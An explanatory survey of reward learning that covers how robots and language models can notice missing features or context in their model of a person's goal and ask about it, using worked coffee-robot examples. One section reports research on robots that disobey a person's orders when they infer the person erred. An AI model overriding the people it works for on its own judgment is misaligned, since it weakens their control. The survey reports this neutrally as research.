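# How learning systems can notice that their model of a human goal is incomplete, and ask about it

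## What it means for a learner's model of a goal to be incomplete

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour, which may be a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two options or a sentence. Engineers use these methods because a goal is hard to write down in full. But a learner can only consider goals that it can represent, and the person's real goal may not be among them. When it isn't, the learner needs to ask the person for help, and it first has to notice that something is wrong. Roboticists and language-model researchers have both worked on this problem, though they often use different terms for the same idea and sometimes mean different things by the same term.

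### A robot, a cup and a laptop

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person teaching it wants the cup to stay upright and well away from a laptop. This example is simple enough to work through with numbers.

The robot compares possible paths with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. The rule works on features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much it counts and in which direction. In a common version the reward is a weighted sum:

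R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + … = Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i, added up over the moments of the path, and wᵢ is its weight. With made-up numbers, two paths might compare like this:

| Feature | Weight | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Length of path | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Reward** | | **1.5** | **2.5** |

The detour wins, because the extra distance from the laptop outweighs the extra length.

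People do not always pick the better option, so the robot also needs a model of how choices relate to rewards. The usual one is the Boltzmann model: people choose better options more often, but not always, with probability growing exponentially in the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and even switching a robot off can all count as choices of this sort. For two paths the formula is

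P(detour) = exp(β·R(detour)) / [exp(β·R(detour)) + exp(β·R(direct))]

The fit parameter β sets how closely choices follow the reward. With β = 1, the person in the example picks the detour with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. With β = 3 the figure is 95%, and with β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. Researchers normally treat β as a fixed number. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe this as standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's comparisons of their answers, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a formula without β amounts to setting it to 1. Fixing it is convenient because β and the weights enter only as a product: double one, halve the other, and every probability stays the same. (Some roboticists estimate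 β instead, to judge whether any goal the robot can represent accounts for what the person did.)

The robot uses the same formula to infer the weights from the person's choices. Suppose it knows every weight except the one on laptop distance, which it considers equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. If the weight were 0, the direct path would score 1 and the detour 0.5, and the person would take the detour only 38% of the time, compared with 73% if the weight were 0.5. When the person takes the detour, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability that the weight is 0.5 from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.38), or about 66%. More choices like this would raise it further.

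All of this happens within the robot's hypothesis space, the set of goals it can represent. With three features, the set contains only the possible combinations of three weights. If the person's real goal is outside the set, the model is misspecified. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct, but don't check whether any of them is.

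A designer could try to list more features, but *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) calls it unrealistic to specify in advance everything that may matter to a person. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, call it impossible for most real tasks. They add that combining the features in a more complex way does not remove the limit. A neural network given the wrong list is as limited as a weighted sum. A designer can instead drop the list and let the network learn from raw states, but then many goals fit the same evidence. From one demonstration of steering around the laptop, such a learner could conclude that the person likes curved paths.

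### Four gaps and the questions that close them

The mildest gap is an unknown weight. The robot measures distance to the laptop, and its wide belief about the weight accurately reflects its uncertainty, as in the calculation above. The robot closes this gap with a comparison, showing the person two paths that differ mainly in how near they pass to the laptop and asking which one the person prefers. Methods for choosing such pairs usually look for the highest information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

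A poorly taught feature is harder to handle, because the robot has already received demonstrations. While demonstrating, the person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes the laptop at ten centimetres one time and fifty the next. Either the person does not care about the laptop or the person was busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues show why the demonstrations cannot distinguish these explanations. They give each feature its own β for how consistently the person attended to it, so the exponent in the choice formula becomes Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ. Indifference makes the feature's weight wᵢ zero and inattention makes its βᵢ zero, so the product is zero in both cases. Conventional methods treat the variation as evidence of indifference, and the deployed robot then passes close to the laptop.

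A question that closes this gap has to name the feature. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* tells the person "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. Later the same year, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons, because someone who struggled to show the feature once may struggle again. Their robot asks the person to compare two paths that differ in the neglected feature and tells them what to look at. The robot also has to set aside features that vary because they are irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the same table, so that it doesn't waste the person's time asking about them.

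If the laptop feature is missing, the robot does not measure distance to the laptop, and the laptop row disappears from the table above. This is mathematically the same as giving the feature a weight of zero, except that none of the person's choices can change that weight. When the person picks the detour, the robot can explain the choice using only the features it has. The cup was equally upright on both paths, so the robot shifts towards the conclusion that the person likes long paths.

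A comparison would not help here, since the robot would interpret the answer using the same incomplete list. It has to tell the person, in effect, that it does not measure something that matters, and ask to be taught. Bobu and colleagues designed the feature trace for this. The person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the thing to avoid is strongest, and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. The robot learns a new feature from the order of the positions along several such traces, then works out the feature's weight.

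A robot that learns its features from data can learn one imperfectly, such as a feature for distance from a laptop that works in the training room but fails in the next one. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) recommends that the robot then ask for more data on that feature, and request a new feature only when one is missing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method for using a person's physical corrections to tell whether a feature is poorly learned or missing.

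A learner may also be missing context, a fact about the case or the person that the task needs and the request leaves out, even if its features and weights are all right. For example, a person asks a robot to take the coffee to Anna, but the robot does not know where Anna sits. Its model already has a variable for Anna's seat, so it can ask "Where does Anna sit?" and fill in the answer. This differs from a missing feature, for which the model has no variable to fill in. Theorists use the term "unawareness" for having no representation at all of something relevant.

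The four gaps fit robots better than they fit language models, which have no list of features that a researcher can read off. Most experiments on language models therefore study missing context. Researchers delete part of a complete request and watch what the model does. Some of these deletions resemble a missing feature. For example, if the person never mentions a house rule against carrying liquids over electronics, the robot lacks information about which outcomes are good, and it can finish the delivery without any sign that it broke the rule.

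### Ambiguous requests and underspecified ones

"Put the coffee on the small table" is ambiguous in a room with two small tables. It has several readings, each a complete task that the robot could carry out. "Take the coffee to Anna" is underspecified, because it has one reading but the robot needs another fact to carry it out. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) makes this distinction exact by splitting the work into two stages. The system first translates the request into variables, constraints and a target, which is the quantity it has to find, and then solves for the target. Ambiguity arises during translation, when one request yields several possible problems, and underspecification arises during solving, when the problem is clear but the given values do not determine the target.

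One example is a word problem: "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" Written as an equation, this is y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1. The wording is clear, but the problem can't be solved without x₀, the number of eggs Janet started with.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that ambiguity tends to be easier to spot than underspecification, because the competing readings are present in the request, while an underspecified request has no such sign of what is missing. Users seldom know what the model lacks, and the model can assume a value for the missing information and answer confidently. The argument is plausible, but it probably slightly overstates how easy ambiguity is to spot, since a listener who thinks of only one small table will not notice the other reading.

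Researchers use "underspecification" in different ways. *LHAW* (2026) keeps the distinction between ambiguous and missing information, and calls a gap outcome-critical only if agents consistently fail without the missing information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, use "underspecification" for both faults, and classify each by whether it affects the goal, the context or the constraints on permitted actions. In one of their tasks, they replace a request for a precise line count with either a request for a suitable summary, which is ambiguous, or a request that names the file but not what to produce, which is missing information. Merker and colleagues call a poorly taught feature "underspecified", although the fault lies in the demonstrations and there may be no request at all. The narrow sense in *QuestBench* is the most useful of these, because the two faults call for different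 questions. A robot can ask "Which table do you mean?" to choose among readings it already has, but before it can ask where Anna sits, it must work out that it needs to know.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

Closing any of these gaps takes three steps, which *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) describes for language models: deciding when clarification is needed, deciding what to ask, and responding correctly to the answer. A learner can fail at one step but succeed at the others, and a single score for the finished task doesn't show which step failed.

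A system that notices a gap may still not ask about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI agents that search for sources and write research reports, sorts responses to incomplete queries into three categories. An "Unaware" agent answers without recognising that anything is missing. An "Assume" agent recognises the gap, states an assumption and carries on. An "Ask" agent stops and asks the user a question. Assuming is sometimes the right choice. Zhang and Choi give the example of "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does. They therefore judge the decision to ask by how much an answer would improve the result, so a system that asks about every possible doubt does badly.

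When a single fact is missing, Li and colleagues count a question as right if it asks for a value that the system does not already have and that is enough to determine the target. Asking how many eggs Janet ate fails because the problem gives that number, while asking how many she started with passes. Robots have no equally precise test, but the same idea applies. Asking someone to compare two paths can help a robot learn an unknown weight, but it does not supply a missing feature, however well the robot chose the paths.

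The last step, using the answer, also takes work. A robot that receives feature traces for the laptop must still build a feature from them and relearn its weights. A language model that is told where Anna sits must use that information several steps later. To test this step alone, Zhang and Choi give the model a ready-made question and answer, so that poor questions cannot lower the result. Huang and colleagues record whether the information a model gathered was enough to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer was right, since a model can guess correctly without having asked anything useful.

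### When the person does not know either

All of this assumes that the person knows the answer. A first-time robot owner may never have thought about how close to the laptop is too close, even if the robot's model already includes distance to the laptop as a feature.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, use a classification from economics to describe what such a person needs. For some features, such as price, people already have a preference, and a clarifying question is enough. For other features, they need to see examples before they can tell what they like. For a third group of features, they need an explanation, as when a shopper who knows nothing about viscose or lyocell has to choose between them. In the coffee scene, the owner might settle the distance to the laptop by watching three paths, and might need to hear how sudden acceleration spills liquid before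 having an opinion about speed.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a writer who asks for an essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone until they have read one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant. Their model treats this as discovery, in which the assistant can bring out only preferences the user was already disposed to have. They acknowledge that real users may instead construct a preference during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. A researcher can test whether a question revealed a preference only if that preference already existed. If the question helped create it, the user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant asked well.

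### Kinds of evidence

Theory and simulation can show exactly when a learner can detect a gap, but only for learners and people who behave as assumed. Robot experiments use real people, but the experimenter usually chooses which feature the robot will lack, and the feature lists are short. Tests of neural networks can show whether a network's uncertainty rises when it lacks something it needs, but they don't test whether it can ask about what is missing. In language model tests, researchers know what they withheld, so they can score the model's question as well as its final answer. However, the reply often comes from a simulated user, a program that has the withheld fact and, unlike a person, can't tire of questions. Training experiments can show whether practice makes models ask better questions, and whether the improvement carries over to tasks outside the training set. Records of real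 users contain gaps that nobody planted, so researchers have to judge what was missing and whether a question would have helped.

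## Theory: why reducing uncertainty does not reveal a missing feature

A robot that can ask questions needs a way to rank them, and it usually ranks them by information gain. This works well when the robot's hypothesis space includes the person's real goal. When a feature is missing from that space, the robot can ask a series of questions that are well chosen by this measure and still become nearly certain of the wrong goal.

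### How a robot chooses its next question

In active preference learning, a robot chooses which pairs of behaviours to ask about. It starts with a belief about the weights, generates many candidate pairs of paths, and uses the Boltzmann model to predict how a person with each possible setting of the weights would answer. It scores the pairs, shows the person the highest-scoring pair, and updates its belief with Bayes' rule. Then it repeats the process.

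Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, score a question Q, with answer q and unknown weights w, by its information gain:

I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | Q, w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. H(q | Q) is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. E_w[H(q | Q, w)] is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the weights the robot thinks possible. The first quantity minus the second equals the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person is sure of.

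An older method ignored the person's uncertainty about the answer, so it could choose useless questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh et al., 2017) used volume removal, which favours the question expected to rule out the largest part of the space of possible weights. Its score is the average of 1 − P(q | Q, w), and with two options it can't exceed ½. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical paths reaches this maximum, since everyone picks each path half the time whatever their weights. A robot that optimised the score perfectly would show the same path twice and learn nothing. The method has worked in practice only because the optimiser usually stops at some other pair, which may be informative. Even then, the two options can be too similar for the person to choose between reliably. For example, a robot that thinks the right speed is somewhere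 between 0 and 10 metres per second may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Under information gain, a question that compares two identical paths scores zero. In simulations and a study with a Fetch robot, the robot learned faster from questions chosen this way, and people found them easier to answer. A robot that chooses one question at a time gets at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it asks about three times as many questions as that sequence contains. Bıyık and colleagues add a stopping rule, under which the robot asks only while the expected value of an answer exceeds a penalty for asking.

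All these results concern information about w, the weights on features the robot already has. The robot even uses those features to estimate how easy a question is to answer. Two paths that look very different to the robot may be equally good to a person who cares about a feature the robot lacks.

### Ten answers about the wrong feature

Suppose the coffee-carrying robot measures only the length of a path. It considers two goals equally likely: the person likes long paths (weight +1) or short ones (weight −1). β is 1, and the two paths in each pair differ by one unit of length. The person actually cares only about distance from the laptop, which the robot doesn't measure, and always picks the path that stays further away.

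With a one-unit difference in reward, people again pick the path they prefer about 73% of the time, so someone who liked long paths would be e (about 2.72) times as likely to pick the longer one as someone who liked short paths. Each choice of the longer path therefore multiplies the odds that the person likes long paths by e, and each choice of the shorter path divides them by e.

Detours around a laptop are usually longer, so suppose the path further from the laptop is also the longer one in 8 of 10 pairs. The odds that the person likes long paths are then e⁸/e² = e⁶, or about 403 to 1, so the robot assigns this a probability of 99.8%. The information gain from another question about length has fallen from 0.16 bits to less than 0.002, so even a small penalty per question makes the robot stop asking. When someone later puts the laptop away, the robot keeps taking the longer path.

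The answers contain no hint of the robot's mistake. If the person did like long paths, the robot's model would predict that they choose the longer path about 73% of the time, and eight out of ten would be the most likely result. About 47% of people with that goal would choose the longer path at least eight times.

The 99.8% only compares the two goals the robot has. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* makes this point about Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The better hypothesis may still predict the data very badly. In the paper's example, the success rate is fixed under one hypothesis and lower under the other, with all lower values equally likely. If all n trials succeed, the Bayes factor favours the first hypothesis by n + 1 to 1, whatever the fixed rate is. If that rate is 10%, a hundred straight successes favour the first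 hypothesis by 101 to 1, even though such a run is almost impossible under it.

Now suppose laptop distance has nothing to do with length, and the answers split 5 to 5. The robot is back at 50%, and it calculates that the next question will provide 0.16 bits on average, as much as the first. It keeps asking about length, although the answers carry no information about the goal. The logarithm of the odds moves up or down by one with each answer, like a running count of coin tosses, and takes 36 answers on average to reach +6 or −6. The robot is then 99.8% sure of a preference selected by chance. In this case, the answers at least fit the model suspiciously badly. If the robot got there in exactly 36 answers, they would split 21 to 15, while its model predicts about 26 to 10. A robot that estimated β could treat the mismatch as a warning.

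An open question such as "Does anything else matter to you?" would help in both cases, but the robot has no reason to choose it. The two goals it is considering differ only in the weight on length, so they give the same probability of a "yes". The question's information gain is therefore zero, because the answer can't help the robot tell the goals apart. A designer can program the robot to ask it anyway, but then has to decide when, and the robot's uncertainty about length doesn't show when the question is needed.

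### When chosen questions do worse than random ones

In this example, the robot would have gone wrong with any representative set of pairs. The way it chooses questions can add another error. Statisticians study this choice as Bayesian experimental design, where each question is an experiment and the learner picks the one with the highest information gain.

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated data from a quadratic curve and had learners fit a straight line to it. In 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each, a learner that chose questions by information gain ended up predicting worse than one that chose them at random. When the learners could fit a quadratic or cubic curve, choosing by information gain sped up learning, and both learners reached the same accuracy.

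Questions near the two ends of a line give the most precise estimate of it, so a learner that assumes a straight line asks mostly there and learns little about any bend in between. In this setting the answers don't affect which question comes next, so even an odd answer would not lead the learner to look elsewhere.

Sloman and colleagues also found that questions chosen by the learner led to worse predictions than random ones. Their simulated preference task had 200 gambles, each offered as an alternative to keeping one's money. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a better description of how people make such choices, with settings that no version of the learner's theory could match. The loss in accuracy was generally greater when the learner's theory was further from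 the truth.

So a wrong hypothesis space is one ingredient and unrepresentative questions are the other. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, add a third. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best approximation within the hypothesis space and f̂ for what the learner ends up with. The squared error on a new case is

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

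The first part depends only on the hypothesis space, so no data can reduce it. The last part depends on whether the learner's two errors have the same sign. If the best approximation is 2 too low, an estimate 1 below it has a squared error of 9, while an estimate 1 above it has a squared error of 1. Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the average error, in which a mismatch between the questions and the later cases multiplies the error from the wrong hypothesis space.

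Active learning can still help under misspecification. Agnostic active learning drops the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis space and aims only for the best hypothesis available. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) describes an algorithm called A² as the first general-purpose method of this kind with a proven improvement over random sampling. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes another, which matches the accuracy guarantees of random sampling and needs fewer answers in favourable cases, such as when the good hypotheses disagree about only a small share of examples. But in the 8-of-10 example, the best hypothesis available is "likes long paths", which agrees with the person 80% of the time, so a method with such a guarantee would settle on it.

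### What the recent remedies can repair

Tang and colleagues' method, R-IDeA, scores questions by multiplying information gain by two other terms. One measures how closely the questions so far resemble the cases the learner will face, and the other favours places where the learner's errors are likely to offset each other. In three simulated tasks (fitting a curve, locating a sound source and timing blood samples), R-IDeA had lower error than asking random questions or using information gain alone. In two of them it also asked the least representative questions, so representativeness can't fully explain the lower error. The method's settings affect one another, and nobody yet has a principled way to choose them.

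Another group of remedies makes the learner rely less on its model. Information gain uses the model to predict the answers and to work out what each would teach, so an error in the model affects both steps. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that can give suspicious answers less influence, and use the same loss to choose questions. In a test with a simulated person choosing between pairs of baskets of goods, the method kept errors low with a correct model, with outliers and with a wrong assumption about noise. They did not test a model that omits something the person cares about. In a drug-dosing task with a correct model, the added caution made their learner perform worse than the ordinary one.

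Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, imagine an opponent who may distort the learner's model up to a fixed limit, and look for the questions that do best against the worst distortion. The matching update raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

new belief ∝ old belief × (likelihood of the answer)^α

With α = ½, the ten answers about path length give odds of e³, about 20 to 1, so the robot is 95% sure instead of 99.8%. After twenty answers in the same proportion, the odds are back at 403 to 1. Assuming noisier people removed the harm in some of Sloman and colleagues' simulations, but here setting β = ½ also gives e³. With either change, the robot still reaches the wrong conclusion, only more slowly. The designer also has to choose α before seeing any answers, so the choice can be based on a suspicion about the model but can't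 confirm it.

These methods help a robot whose model is roughly right or whose data contain some bad answers. They can limit the damage from a missing feature, but they don't give the robot a new feature or a reason to ask for one.

### Inverse reward design: features the designer never tested

A robot can do better with a feature it represents but has never had to use. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive through lava.

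Their method treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the places they had in mind:

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

Because there was no lava in training, a goal that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it both fit the reward function Alice wrote. The robot therefore stays unsure about the weight on lava, even if Alice's function sets that weight to zero. It samples many goals from its belief and plans for the worst of them, which keeps it off the lava. If it planned for the average goal, it would ignore this uncertainty.

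In the simplest tests, the robot has a lava feature. In a harder version, it has only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground, with values that depend on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements, the robot still avoided lava, because some weightings of the measurements penalise it. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every patch into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as target. The robot therefore needs a hypothesis space in which some goals treat lava differently, even if it has no specific feature for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward over those values would come close to the true one.

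Another drawback of caution is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, and it can't tell the good from the bad without asking. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) adds questions for the designer. In its example, Alice designs a flight-booking assistant and forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the best flight in her test set was a non-stop daytime one at $7. Her reward function reveals only that this flight was best. The assistant then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

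The assistant picks these questions by information gain. With simulated users and up to 20 questions, the method did much better in new environments than inverse reward design without questions, and often recovered the full reward function. In a test relevant to missing features, Mindermann and colleagues made the true reward depend on combinations of features and gave one learner a hypothesis space with only simple weighted sums. After its questions, this learner had resolved most of the uncertainty it could represent and had nothing left to ask. Its regret was still high, meaning that it earned much less reward than the best possible behaviour would have. A learner whose hypothesis space included the combinations did well with the same type of question.

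The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the environment where it asks its questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moved the questions to the environments the robot meets after deployment, and reported quick adaptation to new features in simulation. Each cell of the simulated grid is a list of feature values, and the reward function is a list of weights of the same length. A "new" feature is therefore one that already has a place in the list but that the robot has not yet met.

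### Orders that no goal can explain

Sometimes a person's behaviour contradicts every goal the robot can represent. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this to test for missing features. In the paper's model, a person who sometimes makes mistakes orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot infers the person's goal from the orders so far, then either obeys or does what it thinks the person would prefer.

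A robot with the right features can do better than one that always obeys, because it learns to correct the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues gave the robot the wrong number of features in simulations with ten actions and a goal that depended on ten features. With extra features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right ones, but in the long run it still achieved the largest possible gain over always obeying. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Because missing features did more harm than extra ones, they conclude that designers should err towards including too many.

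Their test checks whether the robot would have agreed with each order, based on that order alone. A robot that picks the weights under which the order was most probable will agree with it whenever some set of weights makes it the best option, so if the robot often disagrees, its list of features is probably incomplete. The robot obeys every order during a trial period while it runs this check, and goes on obeying afterwards if it often disagreed. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

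The coffee robot shows how such a contradiction arises. Suppose it offers a person short, medium and long paths, and the person picks the medium one, which passes furthest from the laptop. If only length mattered, the best path would be either the shortest or the longest, so no weight on length can explain the choice. One such answer might be a mistake, but repeated ones are evidence that something else matters. This can't happen with only two paths, as in the 8-of-10 example, because a positive weight on length explains one choice and a negative weight explains the other. A robot designed to detect missing features should therefore sometimes offer more than two options, even if a pair has the higher information gain.

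A failed test doesn't show which feature is missing. Milli and colleagues' robot responds by deferring to the person, which is safe if the person's orders are reasonably good, but the robot learns nothing new about the goal. It could also respond by asking the open question that it would never choose by information gain.

### Does a richer hypothesis space solve the problem?

One could reply that the robots' hypothesis spaces were too small, and several results support this. Sloman and colleagues found that chosen questions did no harm when the learner could fit a more complex curve than it needed. Mindermann and colleagues' learner recovered once its hypothesis space included combinations of features. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, unnecessary features did little damage.

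The coffee example supports this too. If the robot also has a feature for distance from the laptop, it can consider four goals, equally likely at first: long paths, short paths, far from the laptop, and near the laptop. All ten of the same answers agree with "far from the laptop" and eight agree with "long paths", so the odds between them are e², about 7 to 1, in favour of the right goal. The robot is now 88% sure. A pair in which the longer path is also further from the laptop would tell it almost nothing, while a pair in which the two features conflict would give it about 0.07 bits. A robot that chooses questions by information gain therefore asks about the conflicting pair, and a few more answers resolve the remaining uncertainty. The robot with only a length feature could not have searched for such a pair, because it had no way to recognise one.

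The reply therefore holds for any feature that the larger space contains. But someone still has to think of the feature, or give the robot raw measurements and a class of functions that can build the feature from them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the red, green and blue values are enough to distinguish lava, but a linear reward can't use them properly. A neural network could, but its uncertainty (often measured by disagreement within an ensemble of networks) would have to reflect the many other goals that fit the same answers.

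Telling more goals apart also takes more answers. In Tang and colleagues' bound, one part of the error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses and shrinks in proportion to the number of observations. If each feature can have ten weights, k features give 10ᵏ hypotheses, the logarithm of which is proportional to k. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly doubles the number of answers needed to keep that part of the bound the same. This is feasible for a list of twenty features, but not for every property of a kitchen that someone might care about.

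Adding features also makes the remaining gaps harder to notice. Milli and colleagues' test works only if some orders are impossible to explain, and each added feature gives the robot another way to explain them. An option can be the best one under some set of weights only if it sits at a corner of the shape the options form in feature space. With one feature, ten options lie along a line and only the two at the ends are corners. With nine features, ten options that differ in no special pattern are all corners. Every order then has an explanation, so a robot with nine of the ten features that matter to the person will always pass the test.

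## Theory: when a learner can be sure to discover what it is unaware of

Milli and colleagues' test isn't guaranteed to find a gap. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, proved a stronger result for learners that get advice from an expert. Such a learner can start out unaware of variables and actions it needs, discover them through the expert, and end up close to the best possible behaviour. A variable here is anything that helps to describe a situation, including features, such as distance from a laptop, and other facts, such as whether it is raining. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert never makes a mistake.

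### Why unawareness is not a low probability

A robot that is unsure whether it will rain can give rain a probability, but a robot with no variable for rain can't give it any probability, even zero. *Revealed Unawareness* (Schipper, 2010) illustrates the difference with someone buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer pays for any lawsuit, and under contract 2 the seller does. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens. A buyer who believes there will be no lawsuit can be indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but should reject contract 3 because they expect to pay the extra. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits may overlook all these clauses and be indifferent between the three contracts. This buyer acts as if "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" both had probability zero, which is impossible because the two probabilities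 must add up to one.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual model of knowledge can't represent unawareness. In that model, a person considers certain states of the world possible and knows whatever is true in all of them, so they know anything that is true in every state. The paper's example is a homeowner who never imagines that city regulations could forbid a planned driveway. The proof assumes that someone who is unaware of something doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it. It also assumes that nobody can know of a specific gap in their own awareness, and that anyone with such a gap is unaware of the gap. "The owner does not know about this gap" is therefore true in every state, so the owner knows it. But if the owner has the gap, they are unaware of it, and so can't know that they don't know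 about it. So the model can't include an owner with such a gap.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes this reading of the theorem. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces can model at least two of them. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person can know they are unaware of something, as long as they can't say what it is. That point is more useful than the dispute for a robot that asks questions.

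### Beliefs about a growing set of possibilities

Bayes' rule only removes possibilities or reweights them. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, worked out a rule for adding them. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, they take probability from the old ones in proportion, so that for any two old possibilities s and t

new P(s) / new P(t) = old P(s) / old P(t)

Suppose a robot believes that a cup of coffee will either arrive safely (75%) or spill (25%). Someone then tells it that a thirsty colleague might take the cup on the way. If the robot gives this a probability of 20%, the other two probabilities fall to 60% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to one. This is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayes' rule would undo the change. If the robot later rules out the colleague, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities to 75% and 25%.

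The rule also covers possibilities that a person could conceive of but had given probability zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors did not suspect that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water.

Keeping the old ratios is sensible only if the discovery gives no evidence about them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that it often does, and proposes a more general rule that includes an ordinary update. For example, if the robot first hears of lids because every cup in the building now has one, it should also lower the odds of a spill. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) mentions one experiment with results consistent with the rule, and a criticism that the rule does not make unique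 predictions about people's observable choices after they discover a new consequence.

The rule does not assign a probability to the new possibility, and a robot needs one to judge whether a question is worth asking. The robot that knew only about path length gave the question "Does anything else matter to you?" an information gain of zero. If it had put 10% on "something I do not represent", it would have expected about 0.47 bits from a truthful answer, compared with 0.16 bits from its first question about length. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) does something similar for new kinds of object. A robot could hold such a belief, but someone would have to choose the probability.

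### Discovery without an expert

A learner that suspects its model is incomplete could also search for what is missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies a learner that knows it may be missing some actions and can use a turn to explore, which sometimes reveals one of them. In chess, exploring would mean stopping to think.

Whether the learner can be sure of success depends on how fast its chance of finding a hidden action falls from one attempt to the next. If one action remains hidden and the chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first attempt, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the learner never has more than an even chance of finding it, however many attempts it makes. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of still having failed after t attempts is 1/(t + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts and keeps falling. Halpern and colleagues proved that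 the outcome depends on whether the chances add up to a finite number. If they do, no method can guarantee near-best behaviour, even for a learner that knows how many actions are hidden and how much they are worth. A learner that tests a finite list of candidates at random has the same chance on every attempt, so it will eventually succeed.

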